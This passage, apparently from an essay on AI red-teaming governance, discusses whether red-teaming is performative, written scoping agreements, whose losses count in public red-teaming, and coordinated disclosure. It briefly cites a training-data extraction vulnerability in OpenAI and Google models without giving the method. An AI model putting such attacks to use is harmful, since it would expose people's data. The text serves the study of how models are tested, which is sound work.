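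No one withheld a model, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that red-teaming is only for show. Companies normally publish red-team results when they release a model, so a search for published results will rarely find one that was withheld. And when a developer can fix a problem before launch, that is usually better than cancelling the launch. Feffer and colleagues say that their cases don't represent the full range of practice. They also grant that in every case red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which suggests that it was not only for show.

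The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is now a counterexample, though the reports describe internal tests that may not have included red-teaming, and outsiders can't examine the results. The structural part of the criticism also still stands, because an internal team may never recommend blocking its employer's product, and an outside team that does can't enforce its recommendation.

Three of the critics, Feffer, Sinha and Heidari, later helped write *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which proposes a remedy. Under its proposal, the red team and the organisation that owns the system agree in writing, before testing starts, on the scope, the attackers to imitate, and the terms for reporting and disclosure. The red team must demonstrate each vulnerability and argue fairly for how serious it is, and the organisation must work with the team on a fix. The organisation could also add to the agreement the result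 that would make it delay or change the release. If nobody can name such a result, the exercise may still find useful bugs, but it shouldn't count as evidence in the decision to launch.

### Whose losses count

Singh and colleagues ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used", a question that better procedure doesn't settle. At public red-teaming events, volunteers look for faults in systems that companies have already built, and have no say in what the companies build or how they use it. Even paid outside testers rarely learned what happened to their findings. One thought the developers might update their safety filters and content policy after the exercise, but couldn't tell whether they had.

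One reply is that companies and the public often want the same thing. A bank that must refund victims of fraud has good reason to prevent it. Singh and colleagues interviewed an AI governance expert who had helped to organise a public event. She said that people don't want to be involved in the details of design and simply want protection. Public events also teach people how easily the systems fail, which has some value even if the developer ignores every finding.

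Publishing all findings would make it easier to hold companies to account, but it can also help attackers before a fix exists and may encourage companies to run easier tests. Singh and colleagues suggest following the practice in computer security, where researchers tell the system's owner first and publish after the owner has had time to act. Sinha and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when a finding doesn't spread. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

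The bank's interests diverge from its customers' when the customers bear the harm. The bank estimates that the leak costs it $30,000 a year, all from six frauds. This estimate excludes the other 294 customers whose details reached a stranger, because they lost no money and the bank owes them no refund. If the bank ranked faults by their cost to itself, one that wastes $40,000 of staff time would come before the leak, even if nobody falsified the figures.

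The bank could add a field to the record for who bears each loss, and count privacy losses separately instead of pricing them at zero. It could also let someone who represents customers, such as an ombudsman, challenge severity ratings and see which findings are overdue. It could tell the tester who found the leak what it did about it in a single email.
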